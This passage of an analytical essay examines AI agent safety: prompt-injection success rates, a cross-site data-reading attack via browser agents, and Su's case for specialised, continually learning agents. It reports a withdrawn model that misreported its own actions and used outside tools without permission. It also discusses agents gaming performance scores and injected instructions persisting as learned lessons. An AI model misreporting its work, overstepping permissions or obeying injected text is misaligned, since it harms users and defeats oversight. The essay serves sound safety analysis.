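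Claude Opus 5, a later model, did much better. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, again in Anthropic's tests. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This is progress on the kind of agent that Su builds and studies. But zero successes in 129 cases can't rule out a true rate of about 2%, even if the cases were a random sample of real attacks, and attackers will invent new methods. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4, though it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need protection.

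It's hard to say how far other companies have caught up. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different model, includes a Gray Swan test based on 85 recorded agent sessions. The report cautions against comparing models on this test, partly because Gray Swan trained its automated attacker against Claude models.

The measurements support the view that defense lags deployment, but less strongly than they would have in early 2026. The best agents have improved quickly, while many others remain easy to attack. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as agents that work through a computer's command line. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9%. Many of the models were small or old, which raises the average. But scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning were only weakly related to resistance to attack, so a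 buyer can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

Nguyen and colleagues had more success than the *RedTeamCUA* researchers with a simple defense. On a set of especially vulnerable cases, stricter written instructions reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models then did worse at ordinary tasks. Separate models that screen for attacks left the rate at about 44%.

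Agents can also weaken existing protections. Since 1995, the same-origin policy in browsers has largely prevented one website from reading a user's data on another. An agent in the browser may have access to both sites. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents, and in four of them an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site. Unlike in EIA, the attacker needs no access to the site that holds the private data.

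Researchers have put more effort into attacks than into defenses. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 on attacks for every one on defense. A count of papers is a poor measure of how well the defenses work, and it misses much of what companies do in private. Of the papers reviewed, 66% dealt with weaknesses in what agents take in, such as prompt injection, and only 4.7% with how they act, such as the misuse of tools. That leaves little published work on limiting the damage once an injection has succeeded.

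## Whether specialised agents that keep learning would be safer

Approval prompts, guardrails and injection detectors control an agent from outside. In 2026 Su has put more weight on what the agent itself knows. In an interview with Unite.AI, a news site about AI, he argued that agents fail because they lack a working model of their particular workplace. He concluded: "Safer systems will come from making them more competent and specialized." He set out much of the underlying theory in *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise* (2026), a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for software developers. The interview and talk give Su's views alone.

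### The world's smartest novice

Su says in the talk that agents are much better at coding than at other office work because code suits them unusually well. Code is already text, and agents can use tests to check whether it runs. Other work takes place in millions of what Su calls micro-worlds. Two companies may configure the same software differently, and each has constraints that an outsider would not guess. He thinks these micro-worlds vary and change too much for any single model to learn them all in advance.

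Su therefore separates intelligence from expertise. He defines intelligence as the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem from the available context, and expertise as competence built up in a particular domain, where someone can act reliably, efficiently and with judgment. An intelligent agent can solve a problem once it has the right context, while an expert knows which context to look for. An intelligent agent also tends to search more widely for an answer, for instance by trying a hundred approaches in parallel, whereas expertise narrows the search to the few likely to work. If developers only make the underlying model more intelligent, Su says, they will get "the world's smartest novice", which can attempt anything but never accumulates expertise.

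One of Su's examples is scheduling a meeting. A novice looks for a gap in everyone's calendar, but an expert also weighs people's authority and priorities and how urgent the matter is. Su doesn't make the connection himself, but such expertise could help in his 2023 example of an agent that mishears "Sara" as "Satya" and invites the chief executive. An agent that knew the company would recognise that the chief executive was unlikely to attend a routine meeting, and could check the name before sending the invitation.

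The same reasoning explains Su's doubts about static rules. Cases eventually arise that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. Suppose a company forbids its agent to send files to anyone outside. The rule would stop the agent from sending invoices to the company's external accountant, but it would let the agent post a list of salaries where all the staff can read it. An agent that understood why the company has the rule could handle both cases correctly.

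Su also points out in the interview that errors compound. If a task has ten steps, each step succeeds 85% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

The agent would need to get each step right about 99% of the time to finish the whole task 90% of the time. Someone who approves each step could catch some errors, but would be doing much of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

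Su's remedy is continual learning, which he defines as "adaptive compression of experience into reusable structures for future behavior." The experience may be past episodes, facts, procedures or feedback. An agent can compress it by adjusting the model's parameters or by storing it outside the model, for example as a graph or a set of skills. The compression is adaptive because what the agent has already learned affects its later learning. The agent can use the result to plan, recall facts or predict what an action will do.

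An expert also knows when to stop. In the talk, this mostly means recognizing when work is good enough, but for safety it matters more whether an agent knows when to hand a decision to a person. An agent with this judgment would ask its user about the unusual payment but not about the other fifty. Human approval would then be less tiring and probably more effective.

### Do agents succeed only half the time?

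Su's case for specialization starts from how unreliable agents are now. The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience* reports his claim that they complete tasks as intended only about 50% of the time, and notes that NeoCognition has not published a benchmark to support it. Walden Catalyst Ventures, one of the company's lead investors, repeats the figure in *NeoCognition Emerges from Stealth to Build Expert AI Agents* without citing a source.

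The nearest thing to a basis in Su's own research is *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored a year earlier. The paper examined reports that web agents were succeeding almost 90% of the time on a popular benchmark, WebVoyager. That benchmark covers only 15 websites, and many of its tasks have shortcuts. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of the tasks. The same program solved 22% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a harder benchmark that Xue and colleagues built from 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

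They then had people judge how six agents performed on the new tasks. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's computer-use agent on 56%, while the other four managed between 28% and 31%. The average was 39%, so "about half" fairly describes only the better agents of early 2025. Su doesn't appear to have said that the claim rests on this paper. The paper warns against over-optimism based on insufficient data, and a pessimistic figure without a source deserves similar caution.

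Later results vary widely with the length of the task and the method of scoring.

| Test | Agent or model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, October 2025 | SeeAct with GPT-5 | 42.3% of tasks |
| OSWorld-Verified (short desktop tasks), 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (long tasks), June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% of tasks finished; 54.8% with partial credit |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks only, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% with partial credit |
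| Agents' Last Exam, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% |

The first result is the best of the 22 runs listed in an outside evaluation, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The September figures are from the model's launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Agents' Last Exam has over 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields, all done in real software, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

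*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, gives the best picture of ordinary office work. A typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and responding to a message that arrives partway through. Opus 4.8 finished only about a fifth of the tasks, although it did well on short ones.

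"About half" has held up fairly well as a rough description of long tasks, and may even have been optimistic in June. It was already too pessimistic for short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% doesn't show whether that estimate still holds, because in June a partial score of 54.8% corresponded to a much lower rate of finished tasks. Progress has also been fast, with GPT-6 Astra more than doubling the 18.1% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on AutomationBench.

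The failures in *OSWorld 2.0* support much of Su's diagnosis. The agents handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of the whole task, dropping constraints, missing new information and skipping verification. *OSWorld 2.0* also provided a simulated user who could answer questions, but the agents often guessed instead of asking, the failure to escalate that worries Su.

Errors also compounded, with the share of finished tasks falling towards zero on the longest ones. But the errors were not independent. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and an agent with an independent 55% chance of passing each one would almost never finish a task. Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of them, so its failures must have clustered in particular tasks. A single misunderstanding can spoil many steps, while an agent that checks its own work can recover from a slip. The simple calculation therefore shows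 why reliability matters but predicts success rates poorly.

It's less clear that the agents needed more experience of a particular workplace. Benchmark scores have risen sharply with new general models that hadn't learned on the job. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessors at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome, and at keeping to earlier constraints when the user changes direction. If general training continues to fix these problems, Su's smartest novice may need much less local expertise than Su expects. But the benchmarks can't rule out his view, because none measures what an agent would gain from six months in the same job.

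A success rate is also a poor measure of safety because it counts harmless and harmful failures alike. An agent that gets stuck and reports the problem hurts no one, but an agent that succeeds 99% of the time can still delete a customer's records when it fails.

### How far Su's view has changed

In 2023 Su called human involvement indispensable for agents that change things outside themselves. In the 2026 interview he still calls guardrails extremely important, but he now sees the need for heavy human supervision as a sign that an agent doesn't understand its work.

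This is mostly a change of emphasis. He never presented constant supervision as a permanent solution, and his 2023 essay already said that it could become a burden. By 2024 he was arguing that agents would have to explore and learn by trial and error. He also kept working on outside checks, including WebGuard. But he now expects that competent agents won't need much of the human oversight he relied on for safety in 2023.

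The difference matters most when an agent is new to a job. An agent that learns from experience has to start work before it is an expert, so it will be least competent when it first gets access to real accounts and customers. The 2023 essay's advice to be extremely cautious before deployment applies fully to this period. Companies usually supervise human trainees closely and give them more freedom as they improve. Su's two positions are compatible if developers treat agents the same way, but an agent's ability to keep learning offers little protection without the caution the essay recommends.

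NeoCognition wants to sell the remedy Su proposes, self-improving agents, to established software companies, and one of its investors, Vista Equity Partners, owns many of them. This gives Su a financial reason to describe unreliability as a lack of specialized knowledge, though it doesn't make his argument wrong. When the company announced its funding, it had no product available and had disclosed little about its method beyond the idea of learning a world model, according to The Next Web. Outsiders could not test whether its agents were more reliable, let alone safer.

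### When the agent's aims are at fault

Su's argument works best for harm that comes from ignorance. An agent that doesn't know a button places an order will do less damage once it learns this. But an agent might understand its workplace perfectly and still pursue something its user doesn't want, such as a good performance score instead of good work. More expertise would then make it more dangerous, because it would know which records the manager checks and which mistakes nobody notices.

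Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of neural networks, is much more worried than Su about where agents are heading. If developers continue on their current path, he says, "we are basically playing Russian roulette with humanity." The remark comes from a June 2025 MIT Technology Review article excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Are we ready to hand AI agents the keys?* (2025). The article adds that nobody has a foolproof way to make agents act as their developers intend. Bengio's warning provides no evidence that catastrophe is likely, but it concerns a kind of failure that better knowledge of the workplace would not fix.

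A case from September 2026 shows that a more competent model can behave worse. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October but cancelled over safety concerns, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the original report in the Wall Street Journal, says the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the paper that the model had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

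Su could reasonably count the second fault as a lack of expertise, since he thinks an expert knows when to stop. The first is harder to explain this way, because an agent doesn't need to know anything about a company's procedures to report its own actions honestly. Su also describes experts as knowing when to bend the rules, which is useful in a trusted employee but close to what OpenAI's testers found unacceptable.

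Competence and safety can also improve together. On OpenAI's internal test of safety in computer use, whose tasks are chosen to provoke misbehavior, GPT-6 Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had also changed its training to improve the model's conduct, from the initial data to the later grading of its behavior. In its safety overview, OpenAI calls alignment, meaning training a model to act as people intend, the primary lever against misaligned behavior. The improvement therefore doesn't show that competence alone would have made the model safer.

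The same test supports keeping guardrails. When OpenAI added a second model to review the agent's actions, Sol's failure rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. The reviewer made less difference to Astra, the better-behaved agent, which fits Su's expectation that good agents will need less supervision. However, Astra may behave better because of alignment training rather than expertise.

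Su doesn't appear to have replied to the objection about faulty aims. In his talk, he treats failure as brittleness and missing knowledge, and does not discuss an agent that knows the job well but does something else.

### Testing an agent that keeps changing

OpenAI could stop GPT-6.1 Astra because it tested the model before customers had it. Such a test is informative because the company normally sells the same model it tested. But an agent that learns at work could pass every test in September and behave differently by December.

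Stephanie Chan, an AI researcher, discusses this problem in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote she gave at the CoLLAS conference in 2025 and again at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. She says many existing techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static model. One is post-training, in which a developer uses feedback to shape a model's behavior before release. If the model keeps changing after release, the developer can't assume that the behavior will last.

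Chan connects possible solutions to two older ideas. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it knew while learning something new. An agent could, for instance, lose its habit of asking before it deletes files. The other is the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a web, in which changing one may require changing others. A similar effect in an agent would make it hard to predict what else a lesson would change. An agent that learns that one manager approves expenses without reading them, for example, might conclude that approval doesn't matter much elsewhere.

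Su recognizes part of the problem in the 2026 talk, where he lists the trade-off between reliability and plasticity, the ability to change through learning, among the field's open questions. The two goals conflict because reliable systems resist change. He answers that people are a "living existence proof" that both are possible, since they learn a great deal and are still dependable most of the time.

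People show that the combination is possible, but not how to build it in a machine. Human dependability also relies on outside support such as probation, audits and professional licences. The "safety control plane" that Su proposed in his NSF project might supply some of this support, but the proposal is not evidence that it works. Being dependable "most of the time" also may not be enough for an agent that can act thousands of times a day.

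Learning can also make other faults last longer. Instructions planted on a web page might mislead an ordinary agent for one task, but an agent that stored them as a lesson could repeat the mistake for months. Lessons drawn from a tired user's approvals could persist too.

If an agent stores what it learns as written notes or separate skills, a person can read them, delete any bad ones and test the agent again. Changes to the model's parameters are much harder to inspect. Su believes that effective continual learning will need both, so a person could easily check only part of what the agent learns.

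### Many specialists or one generalist

Specialization might also limit the damage from mistakes, since a company could give an agent that processes invoices access only to invoices. It could let testers concentrate on the situations that arise in that job. A general assistant with access to email, bank accounts and personnel files is much harder to contain.

But most of this protection comes from restricting access, and a company could restrict a general agent's access too. Specialization in Su's sense adds expertise to a general model without removing its other abilities. An invoice agent built on a frontier model may still be able to write malicious software. Its expertise in the company's payment system would also be useful to anyone who gained control of the agent.

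Having many agents also means there is more to test. The same product could develop differently at every customer, so a safety test at one company would be weak evidence about the agent at another. Su says that the definition and measurement of expertise will probably depend on the environment. Building realistic tests takes a lot of work even once. *OSWorld 2.0* required 31 web services for its 108 tasks, and two people worked through each task to check it. Several specialists could also cause harm together, with each taking a step that looks harmless by itself.

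Su wonders whether a model might need only a certain level of general intelligence, after which continual learning could supply "unbounded expertise from bounded intelligence." If so, developers could stop building ever larger models, which might reassure people who fear what those models could do. Su presents this mainly as a question about whether the industry needs to keep training larger models. He doesn't say where the threshold lies, and unbounded expertise in a field such as hacking could be dangerous at any level of general intelligence.

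Su doesn't appear to have argued that many specialists would be easier to contain than one generalist. He hopes that specialized agents can learn inside private workplaces and pass what they learn back to a general model, giving it a source of training data comparable to the internet. But this sharing would weaken the separation between specialists that makes them attractive for safety. Bad habits and confidential information could spread from one company to others.
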